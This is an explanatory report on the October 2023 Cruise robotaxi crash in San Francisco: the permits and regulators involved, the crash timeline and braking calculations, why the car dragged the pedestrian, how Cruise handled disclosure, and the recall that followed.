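# The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023 and its consequences for company governance and regulation

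## What was Cruise, and who regulated its cars?

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi company of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then moved again toward the roadside, dragging her about 20 feet in what is known as the pullover maneuver. Cruise did not plainly tell regulators about the dragging. On 24 October, California suspended the company's permits to run cars without drivers. Most of Cruise's leadership left, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxis.

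Cruise started in San Francisco in 2013. GM bought it in 2016, though other shareholders kept a stake for years afterwards. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's dealings with officials after the crash. In its report, which Cruise (2024) published in January 2024, the firm put GM's share at about 79 percent and found that Cruise largely ran its own affairs. By that December, GM (2024) put its share at about 90 percent.

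Cruise began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. It obtained permits for Phoenix in September 2022, began preparing a service in Austin, and by the autumn of 2023 operated in several cities. Cruise drove almost all of its first million driverless miles in San Francisco.

### How a driverless service works

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a car in place of a human. It steers, brakes and accelerates, and it detects and responds to other road users. Its makers design it for particular conditions, such as certain streets, speeds, hours and weather, which regulators call its operational design domain. During development, a safety driver usually sits in the car, watches the system and can take over. Cruise's driverless cars had no safety driver, so people elsewhere had to do whatever the software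 could not.

Some Cruise staff worked in remote assistance, where they could see a car's data from a distance and advise or instruct it, but did not drive it continuously. The remote assistance center, in Arizona, was the first to learn of any crash. Within seconds of a collision, the car generated a recording for staff there to view, with data on its direction and path. Other staff went out to the cars. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, the first of them reached the scene of the 2 October crash within 10 to 15 minutes.

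When the automated driving system fails, or after a crash, the car is designed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the state rules at the time, defines this as a "low-risk operating condition" that the car automatically resorts to. Despite the name, it need not carry the least possible risk. For example, a car may stop where its passenger is safe but block a fire engine. The definition doesn't specify where the car should stop or how it should get there.

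### Who could permit, restrict or stop the cars

At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handles vehicle safety defects and recalls but does not license taxi services. Its 2021 Standing General Order, since amended, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

Companies needed a permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to drive autonomous cars in the state. The DMV issued one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which covers commercial use. For driverless testing, a company had to certify that its cars could operate with nobody inside and that each had a communication link to a remote operator. It had to show that it could pay $5 million in damages, and it had to give police and firefighters a plan for handling the cars. It also had to tell local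 authorities which roads it would use, at what hours and with how many vehicles, but it did not need their consent. Test cars could carry members of the public, but only for free.

The DMV could suspend a testing permit for any act or omission by the company or its employees that made the testing an unreasonable risk to the public. This covered people's conduct as well as software faults. The department normally gave 15 days' notice, but it had to suspend the permit immediately if the safety of people on the road required it. These rules applied in 2023, and the DMV approved new ones in April 2026, as Fredly (2026) reported in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

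Under a testing permit, a company had to report to the DMV every crash and every "disengagement", meaning a switch out of automated driving. Under a deployment permit it had to report neither, according to a fact sheet from the city's transport agency, SFMTA's *Summary of Regulatory Authority Over Automated Driving in California* (2023). So the DMV required less reporting just as a service became commercial. NHTSA's crash reports filled part of the gap, but they did not cover cars that stopped in the wrong place without crashing.

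To carry passengers, Cruise also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers and decides whether a driverless service may charge fares. Cruise first had to obtain a DMV permit, then submit a Passenger Safety Plan describing how it would protect riders. If the DMV suspended or revoked the permit, Cruise's place in the CPUC's deployment program lapsed automatically. The CPUC collected quarterly data on its goals, which included passenger safety and access for disabled people, but did not require any particular level of performance. Cruise and its main rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, asked the CPUC to keep most of those data confidential.

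The city had no power over permits. It could enforce traffic law, but this worked badly against a car with no driver. In an August motion, San Francisco (2023) explained that citing someone for a moving violation is legally a type of arrest, which ends when the driver signs a promise to appear in court. An automated driving system cannot sign one, so officers had no way to cite a driverless car for failing to yield to a fire engine, for which a human driver pays $490 and gets a point on the license. Officers could still leave a parking ticket under the wiper, and a red-light camera could produce a citation by mail.

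### The dispute of summer 2023

In December 2022 Cruise asked the CPUC for permission to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco, at any hour, at speeds up to 35 miles per hour. It could already give free driverless rides throughout the city at all hours, but it could charge for them only in part of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Its driverless cars were already allowed downtown at rush hour, so the request was about fares. San Francisco officials thought fares mattered a great deal because they would give Cruise a reason to add cars. In July 2023 Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, told investors that the fleet of 390 would grow to several times that size within six months, and that the city could absorb several thousand cars.

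City agencies objected that the cars kept stopping where they should not. Callers to 911 had reported 92 separate unplanned stops between late May and the end of December 2022, most of them by Cruise cars. By the time of a CPUC hearing on 7 August 2023, the city had almost 600 incident reports of all kinds, and the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, according to its presentation *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023). These totals included Waymo's cars and covered only incidents that someone had reported. City officials thought the true number was much higher, but they could not check because neither company disclosed its count of unexpected stops.

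The individual cases are easier to judge than the totals. Driverless Cruise cars ran over fire hoses at least twice, which can burst a charged hose and cut off the water, or drag an empty one and knock firefighters off their feet. On 26 July 2023 a Cruise car entered the scene of an active fire, and it took 30 minutes to direct it out remotely. Another drove into a street construction zone in May, left after a worker stepped in front of it, then circled the block and came back twice. In September 2022 a Cruise car failed to yield to a light rail train carrying about 140 people and delayed it for seven minutes.

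Cruise testified that it had physically retrieved stuck cars 177 times, taking 14 minutes on average. San Francisco pointed out that Cruise had not said whether it measured from when the car stopped or from when staff decided to retrieve it. Even 14 minutes is long for a fire crew, because a fire can double in size in one minute, according to the city's presentation. City officials also complained that requests about a stuck car had to go through customer service, a remote advisor and field support. An officer directing traffic could not leave the intersection to discuss one car by phone, while a human driver would have responded to eye contact and a gesture. Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson said it was not her firefighters' job to "babysit their vehicles" (Hetzner, 2023, *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets*).

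The city wanted expansion in steps rather than a ban, with limits on fleet size, no paid service downtown or at peak hours for the time being, and public data on the cars' readiness before each increase. Tech Brew (2023) noted that firefighters', police and deputy sheriffs' organizations also opposed the expansion. Cruise's application drew 39 supporting responses, from business associations and technology groups among others. Driverless cars have an obvious appeal for people who cannot drive, and the supporters also included the National Federation of the Blind, the American Council of the Blind and the United Spinal Association.

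On 10 August 2023 the commissioners approved the application by three votes to one, along with a similar one from Waymo. Their reasons, given in the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), were mostly about which agency should decide what. Under the CPUC's 2020 decision, an applicant needed a DMV permit and a complete, reasonable safety plan, and Cruise had both. The commissioners considered whether the cars could drive safely a technical question for the DMV, which had already approved all of San Francisco at all hours, so the CPUC would not narrow that area or cap the fleet. They said objections to the 2020 criteria belonged in a separate rulemaking.

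The commissioners said that unplanned stops and bad encounters with emergency crews were hazards to passengers and the public, and accepted that minor incidents might give early warning of serious ones. But they treated the city's examples as "anecdotes" that were not enough evidence to change the outcome, and rejected its comparison of injury crash rates, saying it was based on too few miles.

This is a defensible reading of the 2020 decision, because an agency that changes its criteria halfway through an application treats the applicant unfairly. It is weaker as a judgment about safety. The CPUC had never required companies to report the stops, and it conceded that its reporting rules might not yield enough information to evaluate emerging safety problems. Yet it discounted the city's records for not being systematic. John Reynolds, a commissioner in the majority, said in the announcement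 by CPUC (2023) that "we do not yet have the data" to judge the cars against human drivers, but he still supported approval. Genevieve Shiroma, who cast the dissenting vote, thought the lack of data was a reason to wait.

San Francisco also disputed how the two agencies divided responsibility. It argued that the DMV's approval set the most Cruise could do, and that the CPUC, which has its own statutory duty to promote public safety, could allow less. On 16 August the city asked the CPUC to suspend the new authority while it sought a rehearing.

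By then it had new incidents to cite. The day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stalled on three narrow streets in North Beach. Cruise said a music festival more than four miles away had overloaded the wireless network, leaving the cars poorly connected to remote assistance. This explanation was not reassuring, because it meant one overloaded network could immobilize many cars at once. A few days later, another Cruise car drove into a construction site and got stuck in wet concrete, InsideEVs reported in *Cruise Robotaxi Collides With San Francisco Fire Truck, One Injured*.

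The fire-truck collision in that headline happened at about 10 p.m. on 17 August, at Polk and Turk streets. The truck was on its way to an emergency with lights and siren on. An ambulance took the Cruise car's one passenger to hospital with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe. According to Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023), published the next day, the car picked up the siren as soon as it stood out from the background noise and recognized the truck almost as soon as it came into view. However, buildings hid the cross street until late, and the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get around a red light, which made its path harder to predict. The car braked but could not avoid the crash. This analysis was preliminary, and Cruise had the most to lose from an unfavorable finding. If it is right, the system detected the truck in time to brake, but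 too late, or with too poor a prediction of its path, to avoid it.

On 18 August the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet immediately, pending an investigation and corrective action. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, according to the DMV statement that Mission Local (2023) reprinted. The DMV reserved the right to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits once it had the facts. The headline of Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) is inaccurate, because the DMV requested the cut and the city had no power to order it.

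## What happened in the crash of 2 October 2023?

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car named Panini was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market streets in downtown San Francisco, in the right-hand of two southbound lanes. A Nissan Sentra with a human driver was beside it in the left lane. A woman was about to walk across Fifth Street on the far side of the intersection.

Most of the detail about the next ten seconds comes from the engineering firm Exponent, whose partly redacted analysis Cruise published with the Quinn Emanuel report. Exponent's staff inspected the car, went through its recordings frame by frame and questioned Cruise's engineers, but relied on data that Cruise supplied. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, independently pieced the two reports together in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He advised readers to assume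 that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, but he accepted Exponent's measurements and disagreed mainly about what they imply.

### The timeline to the first stop

The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car's bumper touched the woman. The times and most of the speeds come from Exponent. Koopman read the first two speeds off Exponent's graph.

| Seconds from impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
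|---|---|---|
| -7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| -5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| -4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| -2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| -2.0 | The automated driving system drops its track of her | 17.6 mph |
| -1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| -0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
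| -0.25 | The system commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| +1.78 | It comes to its first stop | 0 |

Both cars had a green light when she stepped off the curb. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her path while she was in the Nissan's lane. In the video, she does not appear to look toward the Nissan and seems to be waving, possibly at the oncoming drivers. The Nissan's driver did not brake before hitting her.

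She stayed on the Nissan for about 1.7 seconds, first on the hood and then tumbling toward the roof. During that time, the Nissan swerved left over the centerline and back to the right, carrying her toward the Cruise car, which was about one car length behind in the next lane. She landed face down in the left part of the Cruise car's lane.

The automated driving system had been tracking her since its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, first detected her 38 seconds before the impact. The software correctly classified her as a pedestrian. It predicts the paths of the objects it tracks and plans the car's own path accordingly. It correctly predicted that she would clear the lane, so the car kept accelerating. By 4.8 seconds before the impact, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. However, Exponent found that the system considered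 only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other.

After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software no longer tracked her reliably. It classified her correctly only intermittently, the last time 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car braked because the system detected that the space ahead was occupied, though it had not identified what was there. Cruise had programmed it to presume that such an object might be a person, which Koopman counted among the things that went right.

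The commands came too late to soften the first impact much. The next day Cruise stated that the car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact", as quoted in CBS News' *Hit-and-run driver strikes pedestrian, who is then run over by robotaxi*. The car did brake hard, but it slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit her, and by Koopman's reading of the graph its deceleration passed 0.5 g (half the acceleration of gravity) only after contact. It then stood still for less than a tenth of a second before it began the pullover maneuver and dragged her.

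Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to these events. The car had requested recalibration of its right front camera that morning, but technicians finished the work and the tests before noon. The system was limited by what Cruise had designed it to recognize and do.

### Could the car have avoided her?

Within two days of the crash, Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Guidehouse Insights, said a driverless car most likely could not have avoided the collision, according to *Woman injured after being struck by SF hit-and-run driver* (Howland, Johns and Phan, 2023). Exponent's measurements, which came out long afterward, make it possible to check his claim.

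Take the moment she landed. The car was 21.5 feet from the point of impact and moving at 18.4 mph, or 27 feet per second. The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 0.8 g, which is hard braking, the deceleration is 25.7 feet per second squared:

27² / (2 × 25.7) ≈ 14 feet

That leaves a little over 7 feet, which the car would cover in about 0.27 seconds. To stop short of her, it had to be braking fully within that time. The system took 0.53 seconds to issue the braking command, and by then the car was only about 7 feet from her. The time available depends somewhat on the assumed braking. At 0.7 g, the car needs 16 feet to stop, which leaves about 0.2 seconds.

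Brakes also take time to respond. The car slowed by only 0.5 mph in the quarter of a second between the braking command and the impact, whereas immediate braking at 0.8 g would have slowed it by more than 4 mph. Exponent allowed for this delay and calculated that, to avoid hitting the pedestrian, the system had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed at that moment, so the system had no time to process what had happened.

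Koopman argued that the car could have avoided her completely if it had responded immediately. This is true, but no real system responds in zero time, and Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, granted that readers might reasonably expect some delay. His claim that a slightly faster response would probably have hurt her less is more convincing. If the brakes took a quarter of a second to take hold, a braking command given in half the time the car actually took would have cut the impact speed to roughly 13 mph. Exponent agreed that earlier braking could have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

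In a blog post of 24 October, Cruise described the car's response time of 460 milliseconds as "faster than most human drivers". The post is attached to *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (Kong, 2023), a sworn statement by a CPUC analyst. Exponent's timeline gives a slightly longer time of 0.53 seconds, and either figure would be quick for a person. Koopman replied that the response was not particularly quick for a computer, given how often the industry cites fast reactions as a reason to trust these cars.

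Two seconds earlier, when the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car had a much better chance of avoiding her. It was still about 77 feet from the point where it would hit her. If the system had treated the Nissan's collision as a reason to brake, and had taken the same 0.53 seconds to do so, the car would have stopped about 40 feet short.

This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's summary, which states that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Exponent calculated that the last moment to request braking in time to avoid the impact came 2.1 seconds after that collision. The redacted pages may explain the caution, but the published figures suggest that a system that reacted to the collision could have avoided the impact. When Cruise released the reports, it wrote without qualification that its car "unavoidably struck her".

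The dispute is therefore about whether an automated driving system should be expected to brake for a crash in the next lane. Cruise staff thought it should not, and in internal discussions they called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman answered that it is quite foreseeable for a car to throw a pedestrian into another lane. His argument is stronger. The system only needed to slow down when a car hit someone a few feet away, which did not require working out where she would land. Braking for false alarms can cause crashes, but this was a real collision at city speeds, and the robotaxi's cameras had recorded it.

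Koopman also objected to the Cruise car speeding up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds in which the woman was crossing its lane, before the Nissan hit her. This seemed to him inconsistent with the California Vehicle Code, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down.

Koopman's legal point is weaker than he made it sound. As he quoted it, the code requires drivers to use due care and to reduce speed "or take any other action" necessary to keep the pedestrian safe. A driver with good reason to think the pedestrian would be clear might meet that requirement. The system's prediction was correct, and the car was still more than two seconds from the crosswalk when she left its lane.

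Koopman's argument is stronger as a matter of safe driving. If the pedestrian had noticed the Nissan coming, she might have run back to the curb, straight across the Cruise car's path. Koopman suggested that she might already have been heading back when the Nissan hit her. The system estimated that she was moving at 2.6 mph at that moment, but the published report redacts the direction. If the Cruise car had slowed for her, it would have had more time to respond.

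### Would a human driver have done better?

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Based on earlier research, it assumed that a driver would take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to an expected one. Braking to a stop would take another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. It then considered a driver who reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman, one who reacted to her coming off the Nissan, and one who reacted to her landing.

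The conclusion is clearly right in the last two cases. She landed 0.78 seconds before the impact, so even a driver expecting trouble would have hit her before touching the brake. A driver who began to react as she came off the Nissan would have had 1.17 seconds, well below the range of reaction times for an unexpected hazard.

In the first case, a quick and attentive driver might just have stopped in time, but an average one probably would not have, so the outcome is less clear-cut than Exponent's wording suggests. A driver who started braking 2.0 seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian would have had about 25 feet left, and Exponent's figures imply that the car could stop in about 21. A driver who took 2.5 seconds would have had only 11 feet and would have hit her. Exponent also noted that some drivers would not have reacted to the Nissan's collision at all, because of surprise, glare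 or the pillar beside the windshield.

This is a fair defense against the charge that Cruise's car drove worse than a person before the first impact. It is less informative about whether the car drove as well as it could have. When the Nissan hit the woman, the system had her in view and had classified her correctly, so it did not face the problems Exponent listed for human drivers.

### Who was at fault?

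The San Francisco police cited both the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for breaking the vehicle code. In their report of 6 October, they found the driver "most at fault" for failing to yield to a pedestrian in the roadway and for leaving the scene of a crash that caused injury. The woman had crossed against the signal, but the driver still had a duty to yield.

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers wrote that the crash would "never have occurred but for a human hit-and-run driver", but added that this was only part of the story because the Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian. Koopman called their point about the Nissan "narrowly true". Other road users will keep making mistakes, and an automated driving system has to respond sensibly to most of them, whoever is to blame. The two positions are compatible, since the Nissan's driver caused the emergency and Cruise was still responsible for how its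 car handled it.

In the October blog post that Kong attached, Cruise also described simulations in which one of its cars, put in the Nissan's place, detected the woman and avoided her. This is plausible, since the system was built to predict whether pedestrians would enter its own path, and it did so correctly here. But the simulations don't show how the real car should have reacted to a collision beside it.

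### The rescue, and the driver who left

A bystander's 911 call reached dispatchers by 9:31 p.m. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called emergency services, although remote assistance received a recording of the collision within seconds. Quinn Emanuel's report does not mention such a call, but this does not prove that nobody made one, because the firm was investigating what Cruise told officials afterwards. Still, a company running cars with no one inside cannot rely on a passerby to call for help.

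City crews arrived within about eight minutes of the crash. The woman was under the rear of the car, with a tire on at least one of her legs. Responders used the car's voice link to ask remote assistance to keep the car still. The fire department said Cruise's staff disabled the car remotely, CBS News reported. Firefighters then lifted the car off her and freed her with the "jaws of life", a powered rescue tool.

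An ambulance took her to San Francisco General Hospital in critical condition. The fire department described "multiple traumatic injuries" but did not list them. She survived, and the hospital had discharged her by May 2024 (Mathews, 2024). She had not been publicly identified when Carrier Management (2024) covered Exponent's findings in January 2024.

The Nissan stopped beside the Cruise car, at a slight angle, before its driver fled. The Cruise car's cameras had recorded the Nissan at close range, including older damage to its right side: a broken hubcap, a bent fender and a side mirror hanging loose. Cruise said it had helped police identify the vehicle, but the investigation was still open in May 2024, and Koopman wrote later that year that police had not caught the driver.

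## Why did the car drive on with a person underneath?

The Cruise car drove on because its software classified a frontal collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it could look for a place to pull over after a side impact. It therefore set off again with the woman underneath. Exponent traced the mistake to the last moments before the car hit her.

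### How a frontal collision became a side impact

Cruise's automated driving system included a collision detection system. When its readings passed a threshold, it registered a collision, estimated how likely an injury was and chose a stopping maneuver. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and whether the impact was to the front, rear, left or right. The system put motor vehicles and other large objects in one class, and everything else in a class for "vulnerable road users", meaning people outside vehicles.

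The system located an impact by checking where its lidar had tracked objects just before contact. The woman was so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one leg, bent up and out toward the next lane, remained in view. The detections were too inconsistent to give her true position, and the system placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it.

Exponent found that the software's trouble classifying her as a pedestrian made no difference to what the car did next, because it treated an unidentified object the same way as a person. This makes the design harder to defend, because it allowed the car to drive on by itself after hitting something it already treated as a person, as long as the collision seemed to be a less severe side impact. But people can fall under a car after a side impact too. A cyclist clipped by the front fender, for example, may end up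 in front of the rear wheels.

A second error was in the car's semantic map, a stored map that labels features such as lane edges. Cruise called the pullover an "outermost lane stop", and the car was already in the outermost traffic lane, with a bike lane behind flexible posts on its right. But the map mislabeled the edge of the lane, so the system rejected the place where the car had stopped and looked for another.

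If the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the side-impact error. Exponent nevertheless called that error the root cause and the map only a contributing factor. This is reasonable, because a correct map would have helped only by luck. If the same thing had happened in the left lane, the car would have had a reason to move even with a correct map. Koopman added that mapping errors are inevitable, so a system has to behave safely despite them.

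### Seven seconds of movement

The car stood still for about 0.05 seconds. These are the main events after the impact. The times come from Exponent, except the time of the remote assistance connection, which comes from Koopman's merged timeline.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the woman and the anti-lock brakes activate |
| +1.78 | The car comes to its first stop |
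| +1.83 | The car sets off again, dragging her |
| +3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance connects to the car |
| +5.8 | A wheel-speed mismatch puts the system into a degraded state |
| +8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

The pullover maneuver covered about 20 feet in seven seconds. The car reached 7.7 mph, but its average speed was only about 2 mph.

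Her feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side of the car the whole time. The software detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. The anti-lock brakes and traction control also activated. A slippery road can set off both, so this didn't prove that a person was under the car, but right after a collision it was good reason to stop.

Koopman argued that the car's recent history should have been enough to keep it stopped. The system had tracked a pedestrian until another car hit her a few feet away, and then it had lost her. In his view, a car should not move after a crash until the position of every nearby pedestrian is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. The software would only need to keep a record of who had been close by and hold the car still if one of them was missing, which does not require recognizing a pair of half-hidden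 legs.

The car stopped when it did because its left rear wheel was on the woman's leg and turned at a different speed from the others. The car's diagnostics classified this as a failed wheel speed sensor, according to Dan Luu, who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. The apparent fault put the system into a degraded state, Cruise's term for a reduced ability to drive after a malfunction. The five such states ranged from the mildest, in which a car could finish its shift, to the most serious, in which it braked quickly to a stop in its lane.

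Exponent wrote that the degraded state triggered an "immediate stop", but the car took another three seconds to stop. Koopman thought the car had entered a state that slows it gradually. Either way, the car stopped because of a supposed fault in its own equipment, and the software never detected that the car was dragging someone.

Without that fault, the car might have dragged her much farther. Cruise had programmed its cars to drive up to 100 feet or one full block while looking for a place to pull over. At a meeting the next day, Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet.

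### Could remote assistance have stopped it?

Remote assistance connected too late to prevent the dragging. One operator saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side", according to notes that a Cruise employee took in an internal review. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm this, because one of the two operators in the notes declined an interview and the other did not respond. But the order of events is consistent with a message, reproduced by Luu, in which Gil West, Cruise's chief operating officer, told colleagues that the car had moved one or two car lengths before remote assistance connected.

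Even an alert operator could have done little. If the connection came five seconds after the impact, the car had already been moving for more than three seconds, and the wheel fault began to stop it less than a second later. In that time, the operator would have had to understand a slightly delayed video and send a command. Remote assistance could have protected the woman only if the car had waited for it before driving on.

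The software started the car moving again without human input. The car set off 0.05 seconds after stopping, too soon for a person to have classified the crash. While preparing to brief NHTSA, however, Cruise staff discussed a different explanation. According to Quinn Emanuel, an engineering director proposed saying that remote assistance had classed the crash as a "minor collision", for which a pullover was the permitted response.

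A human driver would almost certainly have done better at this point. Exponent, which had largely defended the car's conduct up to the first impact, concluded that an alert driver would have noticed some kind of collision and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Weighing a blocked lane against a trapped person

After a collision, a driverless car can stay where it is and block traffic, or it can move and risk injuring someone it has not detected. Injuring someone is far worse than blocking traffic, so a designer should not let the car move just because there is probably no one in the way.

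Let B be the cost of blocking the lane, D the cost of moving with a person underneath, and p the probability that someone is there. Staying costs B. Moving costs D if someone is there and nothing otherwise, so on average it costs p × D. Moving is justified only if

p × D < B, or p < B/D

Suppose B is 1 and D is 10,000. The car should then move only if the probability of a person underneath is below B/D, or one in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and nothing Cruise has published shows that its software made this kind of calculation.

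Even if moving with a person underneath were only 100 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should stay stopped whenever the chance that someone was there exceeded about 1 percent. The Cruise car had hit something that it treated as a person and no longer had a reliable position for it, so the chance that a person was under the car was surely well above 1 percent.

The example also shows why it is dangerous to act on a category such as "side impact" without considering how certain it is. Suppose the classification is right 95 percent of the time, and the person is under the car in the other 5 percent. A car that acted on the most likely category would move. But 5 percent is 500 times the threshold of 0.01 percent, so the car should stay still.

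A car can also wait briefly while remote staff check for a person. Koopman recommended this after a collision, regardless of public pressure to keep traffic moving. Cruise said that retrieving a stuck car took 14 minutes on average. If B is the harm from a blockage of that length, and harm grows evenly with time, a 30-second wait does about 0.036B of harm. Assuming that remote staff can reliably see whether someone is there, moving immediately is better than waiting only if p is below 0.036/10,000, or about one in 280,000.

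That assumption is optimistic, because a camera may not show what is under the car and the connection may fail, as it did for ten Cruise cars in North Beach that August. If staff cannot get a clear view, the calculation supports keeping the car still until someone reaches it.

Pulling over would have achieved little in this crash, because the car was already in the outermost lane and could only have moved to another spot in it.

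### Why did Cruise program its cars to pull over?

A car that stays in traffic after a crash may be hit by another vehicle, and its passengers may not be able to get out safely. It may also block an ambulance or a fire engine, which was San Francisco's main complaint in its presentation two months earlier. The stated aim of the pullover was to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

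B should include these dangers, and it varies by location. In the example above, if the car stops on a railway crossing and B is 100 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. A ban on all movement after any collision would therefore be too strict. When another car has scraped a robotaxi's door and nobody is on foot nearby, the robotaxi should pull over, as a human driver would.

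Koopman suggested that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have led Cruise to favor pulling over. He presented this as something "one can imagine" and cited no internal document or witness for it. His inference is plausible, since a company criticized for blocking streets has an obvious reason to get its cars out of the way.

The car's basic behavior predates most of the complaints about stopped cars, which makes those complaints a less convincing explanation for it, at least in the simplest form. Cruise later traced the defect to software first produced in October 2021. The 911 reports of stopped cars that San Francisco counted began in late May 2022, and the dispute over them peaked in the summer of 2023. Cruise could still have foreseen the criticism or adjusted the rules later, and the published part of Exponent's report does not settle whether it did.

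Researchers have seen a similar incentive in simulation. *PlanT 2.0* (2025), a study of a driving model trained on examples, found that the model often kept accelerating after a collision and hit more things. The training data contained only successful drives, so the model had no examples of what to do after a crash. The scoring in CARLA, the simulator the researchers used, could also reward this behavior. A car that drove away might complete its route and score better despite the collision penalties, while one that stayed put risked a "vehicle blocked" infraction that could end the run. Cruise's car moved because its collision rules required it to pull over. But in both cases, designers who account for the harm of blocking the road and underestimate the harm of driving on will get a car that moves when it should not.

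### What the recall changed

On 2 November 2023 Cruise told NHTSA that it was recalling 950 copies of its driverless software, all of which had the defect (recall number 23E-086). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as a fault in the collision detection system. After hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path, a car could pull over when it should stay still. The report does not mention the mapping error.

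Cruise searched its past driving data and ran simulations to find out how often the fault might matter. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 100 million miles in a year would have between one and ten such collisions.

The estimate also looks somewhat optimistic. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles before the crash. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance was about 40 percent if they happen every 10 million miles on average, but only about 5 percent if they happen every 100 million. One crash isn't enough to determine the rate, but it fits the more frequent end of the range better.

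Cruise said that with the new software, the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. The recall report does not explain how. Cruise may have improved the way the system located an impact, or it may have programmed cars to stay still after any contact with a person. The second change would protect people much better, because it would still work when the system got the location wrong. A fix that works only for this crash could fail in slightly different ones.

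The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff said a fix was needed. They asked whether to ground the fleet until they could make the cars better at detecting pedestrians in places such as underneath the vehicle. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, and Quinn Emanuel reported that Vogt called the crash an "edge case". Driverless cars with the defect therefore stayed on the road for about three more weeks.

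Cruise installed the update in its test cars with safety drivers and promised to do the same in its driverless cars before they returned to service. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that none of its software was still running on public roads. There is no record of how well the fix would have worked in driverless service.

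### How safe is a minimal risk condition?

Koopman concluded from the crash that aiming for a minimal risk condition is an inadequate strategy in complex situations, because a car can be stable and stopped while resting on someone's leg.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) makes a similar criticism, arguing that a maneuver made without analyzing the surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk maneuver", even if it happens to end well. The paper also warns that simply stopping can be unsafe. That is a fair caveat, although staying still was plainly the right choice in the Cruise crash.

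Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examined what happens after the car has stopped, which they found most earlier research had ignored. They listed nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop, including a crash of its own, and argued that how it should leave the stopped state depends on why it stopped. A European Union rule allows a fully automated car to leave a stopped state called a minimal risk condition only after the car's own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. A 2024 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is stricter and always requires human interaction before the car resumes driving. Under German rules, a remote supervisor checks the maneuver the car proposes.

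These rules probably would not have helped the woman in San Francisco. Cruise designed the car to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, so it was not leaving one when it moved after its first stop. Even if the European rule had applied, the car might have passed its own check, because the system had misidentified the location of the impact. To prevent such a case, a rule would have to require the car to stay still after a collision until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath or beside it.

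Human confirmation has limits as well. An operator may be watching several cars with incomplete data, and may suddenly have to make a hard decision after a long quiet period. Kröger and Brettin thought errors were likely under these conditions, but they still considered outside help indispensable while the technology is new.

### Rules and practice since 2025

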